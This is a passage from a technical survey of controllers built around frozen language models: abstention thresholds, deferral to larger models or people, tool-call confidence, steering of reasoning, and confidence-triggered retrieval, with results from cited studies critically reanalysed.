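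Recipe B and the selector had almost the same average coverage, but Recipe B's risk was 25.7% and the selector's was 14.5%. This favours the selector, but Terven and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and the selector learned from 2,000 questions while the reinforcement learning used 504, because they had halved its data to save computing time. Training was also so variable that three seeds per recipe are too few to measure it. TruthRL used different data and a different grader, so these runs don't contradict its results.

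On NQ-Open the selector again scored higher than calibrated P(True), but always abstaining would have scored higher than either. The selector's AUC was 0.787, so it still tended to rank correct answers above wrong ones. However, it was calibrated on TriviaQA, and at τ = 0.85 about a third of the answers it released were wrong. At that threshold, answering scores worse than abstaining if more than 15% of the released answers are wrong.

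Strict grading explains part of this. An answer counted as correct only if it matched a reference after minor clean-up. One person reviewed 150 responses, starting from labels that ChatGPT had proposed, and judged that 40 of those marked wrong were correct. These corrections barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA, but they raised its score on NQ-Open to −0.004, with an interval that includes zero. Most responses remain unchecked, so the selector's true score on NQ-Open could be slightly positive.

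### A controller as large as the model

Terven and colleagues' selector is hard to classify as either training a model or adding a controller. The answering model stays frozen and the threshold remains adjustable, but the selector is itself a fine-tuned copy of a 14-billion-parameter model. Its LoRA weights add few parameters, but every judgement requires a pass through the whole network, which takes far more computation than a linear probe.

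Running the selector takes about as much computation as P(True). The main extra computation is training, which takes a little over half an hour per seed. The selector needs only text as input, so a developer could in principle use one to check answers from a commercial model whose weights are unavailable. Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, found that many models can estimate the uncertainty of other models as well as their own.

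It is less clear when a controller needs to be this large. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that good estimates require training through the model's features, which they do with LoRA, and that a thousand graded examples are enough to beat their baselines. But the simple probe in Zhang and colleagues' experiments did about as well as semantic entropy without such training. Terven and colleagues did not test a probe on hidden states, so a much smaller controller might have achieved the same improvement on Qwen3-14B.

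### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

A developer can also ask the model to assess the risk itself, without changing its weights or adding a separate component. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that asks for a confidence value with each answer, states the score for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. In the main experiment, a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and an abstention scores 0.4. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, answering has the higher expected score when 2p − 1 exceeds 0.4. The threshold is therefore p = 0.7, although the prompt leaves the model to work that out.

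After each abstention, Zong and colleagues made the model give its best guess to see whether it had withheld a wrong answer or a correct one. They compared I-CALM with a threshold on the model's stated confidence at equal coverage, using PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts. The last column gives results for a prompt that only told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain.

| Model | Coverage | Risk, I-CALM | Risk, confidence threshold | Coverage, simple instruction |
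|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 35.5% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 32.2% | 33.0% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 51.5% | 57.1% | 0.2% |

I-CALM avoided the near-total abstention that the simple instruction caused in Llama-3-8B. Its advantage over the confidence threshold is less convincing. Zong and colleagues report that it improved abstention quality, measured as the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld, by an average of 28.7%. Most of this average comes from Llama-3-8B, where the measure rose by 78%, compared with a 16% rise for Gemini and an 8% fall for GPT-5 mini.

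All three parts of the prompt affected GPT-5 mini. Coverage rose to 76% without the payoffs and to 68% without the principles, and the released answers contained more errors. Without the request for a confidence value, coverage fell to 25%, and the model withheld many more correct answers.

However, GPT-5 mini did not decide whether to answer by calculating expected payoffs. Zong and colleagues used a prompt that left out the principles and raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100. This raised the break-even probability from 0.70 to above 0.99, but the model still answered about 69% of the questions, and 42.5% of those answers were wrong. When they instead raised the payoff for abstaining to 40, abstaining was always the better choice, yet the published rates imply that the model still answered about 43% of the time. Changing the payoffs in the prompt can make a model more or less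 cautious, but an operator can't use them to set a particular error rate.

Larger models may respond more closely to a threshold stated in the prompt. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that abstention by a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model depended about equally on its own confidence and on the stated threshold. But these two factors and the difficulty of the question explained only a modest part of its decisions (pseudo-R² of 0.136, where 0 means no explanatory power).

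I-CALM is most useful where a developer has neither access to hidden states nor graded answers. Zong and colleagues tested it only on short factual questions and did not compare it with probes, semantic entropy or abstention training. I-CALM can be combined with a controller because each answer comes with a confidence value. Zong and colleagues describe how to set a threshold on these values with a guaranteed limit on the error rate, but doing so requires a graded calibration set.

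## Deferring to a stronger model, a tool or a person

Deferral lets a system answer questions that the frozen model would otherwise get wrong or decline to answer. The controller passes the question to a stronger model, a search engine or a person, and uses the response to answer the user. The frozen model's confidence alone may not be enough to decide when to defer, because the benefit also depends on how likely the recipient is to answer that question correctly and on the time and money that asking takes.

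### Why the least confident question may not be worth deferring

Suppose a small model answers four questions and the developer can send only one of them to a larger model. The table gives each model's probability of being correct.

| Question | Small model | Large model | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

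Without deferral, the expected number of correct answers is 2.30. A controller that defers the question with the lowest confidence sends A, which raises the number to 2.32. Sending B would raise it to 2.70. Question A may depend on a fact that neither model learned, so the system should probably abstain on it. With the scoring rule from the first section and τ = 0.5, the small model's answer to A is worth −0.30, the large model's is worth −0.28, and an abstention is worth 0.

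Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule for a cascade, a system that runs a small model first and a larger one only if needed. If p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities of being correct on input x, and k is the cost of calling the larger model, the system should defer when

p₂(x) − p₁(x) > k

Keeping the question has an expected loss of 1 − p₁, and deferring it has an expected loss of 1 − p₂ + k. The system should choose the action with the smaller expected loss, so with k = 0.05 it should defer B and C. These two losses are the general loss table for several actions, reduced to two actions. If the recipient is always right, p₂ is 1 and the system defers when p₁ < 1 − k, which is Chow's rule for rejecting inputs.

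Thresholding the small model's confidence is as good as the best rule if p₁ and p₁ − p₂ rank the inputs in the same order. This is true, for example, if the larger model is equally accurate on every input. The condition fails in the table because A has the lowest p₁ but only the third-largest gain.

Jitkrittum and colleagues demonstrated such failures with image classifiers. In one test, the larger model was trained on every dog photograph in the training data but only a few per cent of the other images. A confidence threshold sent it many photographs that it classified even less accurately than the small model did. In another test, some classes had random labels, so deferring those images used calls to the larger model without improving accuracy.

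The proposed remedy is a small network that reads the small model's class probabilities and predicts the difference in correctness between the two models. The training label is +1 if only the larger model was right, −1 if only the small one was, and 0 otherwise. The larger model is needed to produce the labels but not to decide whether to defer. In the cases where confidence thresholds fail, this learned rule was more accurate than a threshold at the same deferral rate. With a general-purpose larger model it had little or no advantage, and in one specialist setting it overfitted its training examples. Learning a deferral rule is therefore most useful when the recipient's errors are concentrated on recognisable inputs.

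### How often two language models fail together

*Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) reports the results of two language models on the same 1,300 school arithmetic problems. The models are 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

| | Large model right | Large model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small model right | 1,026 | 73 |
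| Small model wrong | 147 | 54 |

The small model solves 84.5% of the problems and the large one 90.2%. A controller that detected every error of the small model would defer 201 problems, but the large model also fails on 54 of them. Deferring only the other 147 would give the same accuracy, 95.8%. This is higher than the large model's accuracy because the system keeps the small model's correct answers to 73 problems that the large model gets wrong.

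Those 73 problems contradict a common simplification. Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What I Don't Know*, assume that the small model makes every mistake the large one makes. Here, more than half of the large model's 127 errors were on problems the small model solved. (Their method also differs from a controller on a frozen model, since they fine-tune the small model to be confident when it is right and to spread its probability evenly when it is wrong.)

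A cascade can waste computation if it defers too often. If the small model uses 20% as much computation as the large one, deferring every question uses 120% as much as running the large model alone, because both models run. At this ratio, a cascade saves computation only if it defers fewer than 80% of the questions.

### Long answers and token probabilities

A language model's confidence is harder to summarise than an image classifier's because an answer has many tokens. *Language Model Cascades* (Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) studied how this affects deferral. Sequence probability, the product of the token probabilities, shrinks with every token, so a threshold on it defers too many long answers.

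The plain product of token probabilities gives length too much weight, so the controller defers too many long outputs. The geometric mean removes this bias but can introduce the opposite one. In one translation task, later tokens tended to have higher probabilities, so long outputs had higher averages and the controller deferred too many short ones. Length still carried some information about quality, since some of the longest translations were bad ones that kept repeating the same phrase.

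Gupta and colleagues instead trained a small network on quantiles of the token probabilities, such as the lowest one, together with their sum and average. For tasks with right and wrong answers, the label was 1 if the large model was right and the small one wrong. The table shows each method's relative change in quality averaged over all deferral rates, compared with random deferral.

| Task | Sequence probability | Geometric mean | Learned rule |
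|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | −13.1% | +3.6% | +15.5% |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | −2.6% | −0.3% | +10.4% |
| French to English translation | +2.8% | −1.0% | +3.0% |
| Questions in Swahili | +9.7% | −5.2% | +5.2% |

On two of these tasks, deferring by sequence probability was worse than deferring at random. The learned rule was the most consistent method but not always the best. The models were two sizes of FLAN-T5, an older family. They were so weak at trivia that the 15.5% improvement is little more than one percentage point. The length problem follows from multiplying probabilities, so it also affects newer models.

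### Two heads on one frozen model

Ghasemabadi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Head Latent Control*, describe a controller that can defer, call a tool, ask the user for information, abstain or answer. It consists of two small networks, called heads, that read the hidden states of a frozen model:

1. The frozen model writes a response. The controller takes the hidden states of the generated tokens, leaving out those of the prompt, and compresses them to a fixed size.
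2. The Capability Head reads the final layer and outputs a score from 0 to 1 for how adequate the model is for the task. If the score is below 0.8, a larger model takes over.
3. Otherwise the Resolution Head reads a middle layer and outputs one score each for requesting information, calling a tool and abstaining. If the highest score is above 0.5, the system takes that action.
4. If no score is above 0.5, the system uses the response as it is.

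With a capability score of 0.86 and resolution scores of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the system would call a tool. If the capability score were 0.60, it would call the larger model regardless of the resolution scores. Checking capability first could cause unnecessary deferrals. If a question lacks essential information, the small model's response may well get a low capability score, and the system would then send the larger model a question it can't answer either.

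The two heads learned from different labels. For the Capability Head, the frozen model responded to 120,000 examples, including charts, mathematics, phone screens and trivia. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference answer, and the head learned to predict that score. The Resolution Head learned from When2Call, a dataset about when to call tools. A language model labelled each request with the right action, and the head learned to predict that label even when the frozen model had chosen a different action. For a 9-billion-parameter model, generating the data and training both heads took less than a day on one GPU.

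The capability score estimates only p₁, so the controller depends on the condition Jitkrittum and colleagues identified. The score is also not well calibrated. Its calibration error was 0.14 for one 4-billion-parameter model, so 0.8 is better understood as a tuned setting than as an 80% chance of success.

Ghasemabadi and colleagues tested deferral on up to six benchmarks, most of which combine images and text. The table shows average scores for four of their model pairs. The "random" column, calculated from their figures, gives the score a system would reach by deferring questions at random at the same cost.

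| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Random | Controller | Cut in paid cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 9B and 27B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 53% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4B and 32B | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 47% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2B and 32B | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 27% |
| Gemma, 4B and 31B | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 27% |

The controller beats random deferral by 2 to 4 points, so the capability score helps select which questions to defer. But much of the result comes from using the large model for part of the work.

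Prompting the small model to decide when to defer worked badly. Qwen3.5-9B was told not to answer if it was unsure, but it declined to answer only 4 of 1,581 questions about locating items on a screen and 28 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions. Scores stayed at about the level of the small model alone.

The largest saving was on AndroidWorld, where an agent carries out tasks on a phone and the controller chooses a model at every step.

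| System | Success rate | Small-model calls | Large-model calls | Paid cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.47 | 3,250 | 0 | $0 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.58 | 0 | 3,595 | $2.70 |
| Both, with controller | 0.60 | 3,667 | 300 | $0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.51 | 2,282 | 0 | $0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.59 | 0 | 2,854 | $1.49 |
| Both, with controller | 0.56 | 2,170 | 470 | $0.21 |

The first pair cut the paid cost by 90.7% and matched the large model's success rate. The second cut it by 85.8%, but its success rate was 3 points lower than the large model's. These percentages treat the small model as free because it runs locally. If computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters and both models are counted, the savings are about 78% and 59%. These figures are a better guide for a developer who pays for both models.

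The small model normally finishes its response before the controller decides. To save some of that local computation, Ghasemabadi and colleagues also trained a Capability Head on only the first 200 tokens. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model, deciding early lowered the average score from 0.66 to 0.65 and raised the paid cost from $8.40 to $9.38, because it led to some additional calls to the large model.

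*Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence* points out that when the small model can abstain by itself, moving a single deferral threshold also changes how often the system abstains. It proposes taking into account whether the small model returned a value or abstained.

### Whether to call a tool, and whether the call is right

On When2Call, the Resolution Head chose the right action more often than the frozen model did. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 65.1% for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 57.9% to 69.5% for Qwen3.5-4B. The head was trained on data from the same source, so these results don't show how well it would handle other kinds of request.

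Ghasemabadi and colleagues also used the Capability Head to decide when to search the web for answers to trivia questions. With it, Qwen3-VL-4B made 518 searches instead of 67, and the number of questions where it needed to search but didn't fell from 708 to 244. The reported score rose from 0.292 to 0.756.

That score appears to count every necessary search as a success, so it doesn't measure the share of questions answered correctly after a real search. In every row of the results, it equals 1 minus the number of missed searches divided by 1,000, so a system that searched for everything would score 1. The figure for this model is also inconsistent with the others. The model knew 23.1% of the answers without searching, and 87.1% of its 518 searches were necessary, which adds up to 0.68. The head finds many questions that need a search, but the experiment doesn't establish how many more correct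 answers users would get. The head's training data also included trivia questions from the same dataset.

A model that rightly decides to use a tool can still write the wrong command. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that is asked to delete one file and writes a command that deletes the whole file system. Before the system runs a proposed tool call, the paper's controller estimates the probability that the call is correct.

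The method, MICE, takes the calculation that normally turns the last layer's hidden states into text and applies it to every layer of the frozen model. It then measures how similar each layer's text is to the actual tool call. A small classifier combines these similarities with the probability of the call, calculated without the formatting tokens that appear in every call. The idea is that a call is more trustworthy if it takes shape gradually over the later layers than if it changes abruptly at the end.

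The threshold depends on the damage a wrong call could do. With a loss of L for a wrong call and a gain of 1 for a correct one, it is L/(1 + L), as in the first section. Subramani and colleagues use three levels of risk:

| Risk | Loss from a wrong call | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/9 | 0.1 |
| Medium | 1 | 0.5 |
| High | 9 | 0.9 |

The experiments used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and 750 requests involving 50 tools. The raw probabilities had calibration errors between 0.18 and 0.31. MICE with a random forest reduced these to between 0.03 and 0.04, but rescaling the raw probabilities did about as well. At medium and high risk, decisions based on MICE gained more than those based on rescaling, because MICE separated correct from wrong calls better. At low risk, running every call was already close to the best policy.

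### Agents that act in steps

An agent may need to defer many times in one task, and a single wrong step can ruin the rest of the task. *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) therefore decides at each step whether to defer. A small model reasons about the situation and proposes an action. If the action's perplexity, here the average of −log p over its tokens, is above a threshold, a large model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead.

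The small model's uncertainty was measured on its action because the action was more informative than the reasoning. On 2,411 steps that GPT-5.2 had labelled as sensible or mistaken, perplexity had an AUC of 0.684 when computed on the action and 0.616 when computed on the reasoning. The threshold was then set so that the uncertainty would trigger about five deferrals per task. Setting the threshold this way uses no graded answers, so it controls the number of deferrals but not the error rate.

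On ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, Qwen3-80B completed 68.3% of tasks alone. When it could defer to GPT-5.2, it completed 80.8%, compared with 78.3% for GPT-5.2 alone. GPT-5.2 took about 15% of the steps, and the total cost was $16 instead of $45. In MiniGrid, a maze with a locked door, deferral raised success from 85.5% to 95.0%, but GPT-5.2 alone reached 99.0%.

Deferring at random steps, with about the same number of calls, also raised success on ALFWorld, to 77.0%. Roughly 70% of the improvement therefore came from calling a better model occasionally, and the remaining 3.8 points are not much larger than the random variation in the results. In MiniGrid, the advantage over random deferral was 2 points.

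One reason may be the timing of the calls. On ALFWorld, most uncertainty-based deferrals came late in the task. Piatrashyn and colleagues explain that the small model becomes more uncertain as a failing attempt goes on. By then, the large model has to repair the situation as well as choose the next action, and it must process a longer history, which makes the call more expensive.

Farzaneh and Simeone identify a different problem, which is that longer reasoning can stop a small model from deferring when it should. They took arithmetic problems that the 7-billion-parameter model got wrong and measured the perplexity of its answer at different points in its reasoning. On average, perplexity fell as the reasoning grew longer, so the model became more confident in a wrong answer. Partway through, perplexity was still above the deferral threshold, and the system would have called the larger model.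 By the end, it was below the threshold, and the system would have kept the wrong answer.

Their system, "Think Short, Defer Smart", therefore stops the reasoning early. A probe on the hidden states estimates whether the answer has settled. To train it, they cut off the reasoning at regular intervals, made the model answer, and labelled a point as settled if that answer and all later ones matched the final answer. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the model answers. If the answer's perplexity is above a second threshold, the system defers. They choose the two thresholds together, with a statistical guarantee on average performance and the share of deferred steps.

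| Method, on arithmetic problems | Accuracy | Deferred | Small model's reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 85.2% | 0% | 173 |
| Full reasoning, then deferral | 86.4% | 8.2% | 173 |
| Early stopping, then deferral | 89.0% | 25.5% | 18 |
| Large model alone | 90.6% | 100% | none |

Stopping early led to three times as many deferrals, which largely explains the higher accuracy. Dividing the gain over the small model by the share of deferred problems gives about 0.15 for both methods, so the average deferral was equally useful. This mildly favours early stopping, since additional deferrals usually bring smaller gains. But a lower perplexity threshold after full reasoning might have achieved much the same accuracy. The perplexity measurements don't show whether it would, because they cover only wrong answers. If confidence in correct answers rises just as much, perplexity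 still ranks answers as well as before, and a new threshold is enough.

The probe may not be necessary either. In a separate comparison on the same problems, stopping after a fixed 80 tokens gave 93.3% accuracy with 15.9% of problems deferred, while the probe gave 91.3% accuracy with 22.1% deferred. However, the probe used only 17 reasoning tokens.

On a set of short programming problems, early stopping alone lowered the success rate from 71.9% to 62.0%. Deferring about a third of the problems to a 32-billion-parameter model brought it back to 71.4%. Together, early stopping and deferral cut the small model's reasoning by 64% but solved no more problems than the small model did without early stopping. These experiments support recalibrating the deferral threshold whenever the length of the reasoning changes, though the evidence that long reasoning suppresses deferral comes from one small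 model on one kind of problem.

### Handing questions to a person

Shen considers a small model that answers some questions itself and leaves the rest to a person, based only on the confidence the model states. For each of 22 combinations of model and question set, Shen used 200 graded questions to look for a threshold that keeps the error rate of the model's own answers below a limit, with 95% confidence.

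With a limit of 20%, only three combinations had such a threshold, and with a limit of 10% none did.

| Model and questions | Error rate without deferral | Share answered by the model | Error rate of those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, school science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, school science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

The first two models were well within the limit without deferring anything. Deferral was needed to meet the limit only in the third case. Gemma3-12B was also within the limit on the science questions, with an error rate of 10.8%, but it had no certified threshold, presumably because 200 questions were too few to prove it.

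Calibration cannot improve how a score ranks answers, so it cannot help a reviewer find the wrong ones if the original score doesn't. Gemma3-12B's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.509 on the science questions, where 0.5 is chance, so a reviewer who received its least confident answers would get close to a random sample, in which about nine out of ten answers were already right.

The certificate covers only the questions that the model keeps. Whether the whole system improves depends on the person. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-14B would pass on 56.4% of the questions. If the reviewer gets a share h of those wrong, the overall error rate is

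0.436 × 14.2% + 0.564 × h

This is lower than the model's own 21.5% only if h is below about 27%. A reviewer with a 10% error rate on the deferred questions would bring the total down to 11.8%, while one with a 35% error rate would raise it to 25.9%. The comparison depends on the reviewer's accuracy on those questions, which may be harder than average for people too.

Reviewers' workload matters too. At 10,000 questions a day, this threshold would send them 5,640, which would take 188 hours at two minutes each. Shen measured neither the accuracy nor the workload of human reviewers. Alves and Vermeersch counted the wrong answers in their probe's review queue, but not how many of them a person would correct. Before relying on human review, a developer would need to give reviewers a sample of deferred questions with known answers and record their errors and the time they take.

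## Changing how the frozen model generates

Most of the controllers described so far take the frozen model's answer as it is and decide what to do with it. A controller can also try to get a better answer from the same model. The shallowest interventions change only the text the model reads, by stopping or restarting its reasoning or by fetching documents. A deeper intervention changes the token probabilities after the network has computed them, and the deepest edits the network's hidden states.

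### Repeating a finished attempt

Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026), in *CoRefine*, describe a controller with about 211,000 parameters that judges a complete attempt at a mathematics problem. It reads one number per token, calculated from the 20 likeliest candidates for that token:

C = −(1/20) × Σ log P(j)

This value is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the logarithms of the other 19 probabilities are then very negative. For example, with two candidates, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31.

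1. The frozen model writes an attempt, typically 5,000 to 20,000 tokens long, and the system records C for every token.
2. The controller averages these values within 16 successive stretches of the attempt. Jin and colleagues found that finer detail made its decisions worse.
3. A small convolutional network turns the 16 averages into probabilities for three actions: halt and accept the answer, rethink it, or try an alternative approach. The controller takes the likeliest action.
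4. Unless the action is to halt, the model receives the problem again with a summary of its earlier attempts and an instruction to check the reasoning or to use a different method. The loop can run up to 20 times.

Confidence over the whole attempt matters because early confidence is misleading. On average, wrong attempts started with slightly higher confidence than correct ones and ended with clearly lower confidence.

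The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics competitions with 30 problems each. The comparison method samples 20 independent attempts and takes the most common answer.

| Model | One attempt | Vote of 20 | CoRefine | Tokens saved compared with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B | 74.4% | 85.3% | 86.2% | 73% |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.5% | 80.2% | 80.9% | 84% |
| PaCoRe-8B | 72.7% | 86.2% | 85.2% | 40% |

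CoRefine was therefore about as accurate as the vote and used far fewer tokens. Jin and colleagues advertise a 190-fold saving, but they get that figure by comparing CoRefine's average of 2.7 attempts with a vote over 512 attempts. On DeepSeek-8B, that larger vote was less accurate than the vote over 20. CoRefine saves less time than tokens because each attempt has to wait for the previous one. With Qwen3-32B, it took longer than the vote over 20 on two of the four competitions.

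It is less clear how well the controller chooses. It predicted the right action for 83% to 84% of held-out attempts, but always predicting "halt" would score about 70%, because about 70% of the attempts were correct. For many wrong attempts, nobody knew which kind of retry would have worked, so a hand-written rule assigned the label using the same confidence values that the controller takes as input. The accuracy figure is therefore weak evidence that the controller picks the right kind of retry.

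Jin and colleagues also report that, in a variant that explores several attempts in parallel, the controller is right 92.6% of the time when it confidently halts. On 94 of 120 problems, at least half of the controller's decisions were to halt, and the system solved 87 of these. On the hardest competition it solved 16 of 20. The researchers took the training data from 30% of the problems and reserved the rest for evaluation, but this count covers all 120, so it appears to include problems used to train the controller.

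An extension to biology questions shows a risk of pushing a model to answer. When Qwen3-32B could choose "insufficient information", its share of correct answers fell from 38.5% to 3.4%. A controller raised the share to 16.3% by either accepting this choice or asking again without offering it. Random guessing among the four substantive answers would get 25% right, and the measure doesn't penalize wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show that overruling the refusals was worthwhile.

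### Steering the reasoning as it unfolds

CoRefine acts only after an attempt is complete. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a controller that intervenes at paragraph breaks while the frozen model is still reasoning. The controller is a 4-billion-parameter language model that reads the text of the reasoning instead of confidence values. At each break, it either lets the frozen model continue or appends a short prompt for it to reason more concisely, skip to the essential steps, or conclude and answer.

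The controller learned by reinforcement learning from the final results. For each training problem, the system produced a group of attempts and rewarded them as follows, where L is an attempt's length and the maximum and minimum cover only the correct attempts:

correct: 1 + 0.5 × (L_max − L)/(L_max − L_min)

wrong: −1

Three correct attempts of 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens would receive rewards of 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A wrong attempt gets no extra reward for being short, so the controller gains nothing by cutting off reasoning the model still needs.

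Wen and colleagues trained the controller with one reasoning model and then attached it to others without further training. The table shows averages over four mathematics and science benchmarks. The benchmarks differ slightly between the first two models and the last two.

| Reasoning model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with MetaCtrl | Reduction in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (used in training) | 53.3% | 59.0% | 47% |
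| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | 46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | 54% |

The token counts exclude the controller's own computation, although Wen and colleagues report that total running time also fell when both setups had the same GPU memory. The shorter reasoning is a more dependable result than the higher accuracy. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy with the first model rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems. With four other reward settings, it fell to between 31% and 44%.

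Training mattered more than the controller's size. Large general-purpose models given the same choice of actions but no training for the task often cut the reasoning short. The best of them, the 552-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, averaged 7.6 points lower than MetaCtrl across five benchmarks. Before training, MetaCtrl's model selected concise reasoning in 87% of its decisions on the hardest problems in one benchmark. After training, it did so in 8% and usually let the reasoning continue.

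MetaCtrl needs no token probabilities or hidden states, so it could work with any model that a developer can pause and resume with added text. But it doesn't estimate the probability that the answer is right, and neither does CoRefine, which outputs probabilities of actions. An operator who wants to apply the p > τ rule to the final answer needs a separate, calibrated score.

### Inserting doubt into the text

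A simpler design would drop the controller and have the model write its confidence after every step, then go back whenever its confidence drops. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested the two abilities this requires. Four models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solved mathematics problems step by step. After each step, they stated their percentage confidence in that step and in the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5 then located the first error in each faulty solution. Theron checked 30 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 28.

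The models' stated confidence almost never reflected their errors. At the first wrong step, it still averaged between 95.1% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at 8.7% of errors for Llama-3.1-8B and at no more than 1.6% for the other three models. Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence separated sound steps from faulty ones with an AUC of 0.500 to 0.561.

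Yet the models did react to doubt expressed by someone else. Theron cut solutions off right after the first error, replaced both percentages with either 95% or 10%, and let the model continue. It also made the same replacement in sound solutions to measure the damage from a false alarm.

| Model | Errors repaired, 95% marker | Errors repaired, 10% marker | Sound solutions kept, 95% marker | Sound solutions kept, 10% marker | Break-even precision |
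|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 27.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6% | 20.8% | 81.8% | 68.8% | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7% | 8.4% | 69.7% | 62.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0% | 24.5% | 93.8% | 75.7% | 45% |

The last column gives the break-even precision, the share of flagged steps that must be wrong for the marker to do more good than harm. It equals h/(g + h), where g is the additional share of faulty solutions that the marker repairs and h is the additional share of sound solutions that it spoils. For Llama this is 13.0/(10.2 + 13.0) = 56%. A controller with a calibrated estimate of the probability that a step is wrong could use this figure as its threshold, as long as the errors it flags are as easy to repair as the average error.

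These thresholds are probably too low. The realistic alternative to inserting 10% is to leave the model's own percentages in place. Compared with that, inserting 10% raised the share of errors repaired by only 7.4 points for Llama and 1.8 for Mistral. Theron did not measure how many sound solutions survive with their original percentages, so the corrected thresholds are unknown. False alarms also accumulate across steps. If five sound steps precede an error, a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of sound steps has a 23% chance of interrupting at least one of them.

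Telling the models to re-examine their work whenever confidence was below 50% made both effects stronger in Llama. With the low marker, it then repaired 32.5% of errors but kept only 53.4% of sound solutions, down from 76.2%. The bottleneck is therefore finding the error. A better detector may be hard to build, since the trace probes that Subhnil and colleagues tested were also poor at locating the step that ruined an attempt. Theron measured only stated percentages, so the token probabilities might have changed in response to some of the errors. The results also don't cover larger models or those trained to reason at length.

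### Fetching documents when an internal signal drops

A controller can monitor the model's hidden states during generation and fetch documents when those states indicate doubt. *CTRLA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built mainly on Mistral-7B.

They first looked for a direction in the hidden states that represents confidence, using a method that needs no graded answers. They ran the model on the same statements twice, once with a prompt to pretend to be a confident person and once with a prompt to pretend to be an unconfident one. For each token and layer, they subtracted the hidden state under the unconfident prompt from the one under the confident prompt. They then took the direction along which these differences varied most (the first principal component).

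During generation, the controller scores each token by multiplying its hidden state by the confidence direction at every layer, averaging the results, rescaling the average, and subtracting a threshold. It ignores common words and anything that has already appeared in the text. If any remaining token in a sentence scores below zero, the system writes a search query, retrieves documents, and has the model write the sentence again.

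The same paper adds a second direction, for honesty, and edits the model by adding 0.3 times this direction to its hidden states at every token. The edit led the model to admit ignorance more often. When it did, its hidden states did not look unconfident, so the confidence monitor missed these refusals. Liu and colleagues had to add a separate rule that recognises refusals by their wording.

CtrlA correctly answered 76.4% of TriviaQA questions and 61.8% of PopQA questions. A system that retrieved once for every question reached 62.7% and 51.9%, and FLARE, which retrieves when token probabilities are low, reached 72.4% and 48.3%. On two sets of questions that combine several facts, CtrlA with Llama-2-7B got 34.3% and 32.3% exactly right, compared with 30.2% and 27.9% for the best competing method on the same model.

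It is uncertain how much of this comes from good timing. Across the thresholds tested on TriviaQA, the system retrieved for at least 80% of questions, and accuracy stayed between about 69% and 71%. Other components had larger effects. Switching to a different search method raised accuracy on PopQA from 37.7% to 44.1% with the same type of query, and the honesty edit added 3.3 points. The confidence direction correctly classified 89 of 100 questions as answerable or unanswerable, but as Dong and colleagues' experiments showed, doubt about an answer doesn't imply that a document will improve it.

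### Changing the token probabilities

A system can also alter the network's output before choosing a token, without changing the network's computation. DoLa, a method from 2023, computes next-token probabilities from both an earlier layer and the final layer, and favours tokens whose probability rises between the two. The idea is that facts emerge in later layers, while earlier ones reflect common word patterns. Suppose the earlier layer gives "Sydney" 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.1, and the final layer gives them 0.5 and 0.4. Canberra's probability has quadrupled and Sydney's has not changed, so the system writes "Canberra".

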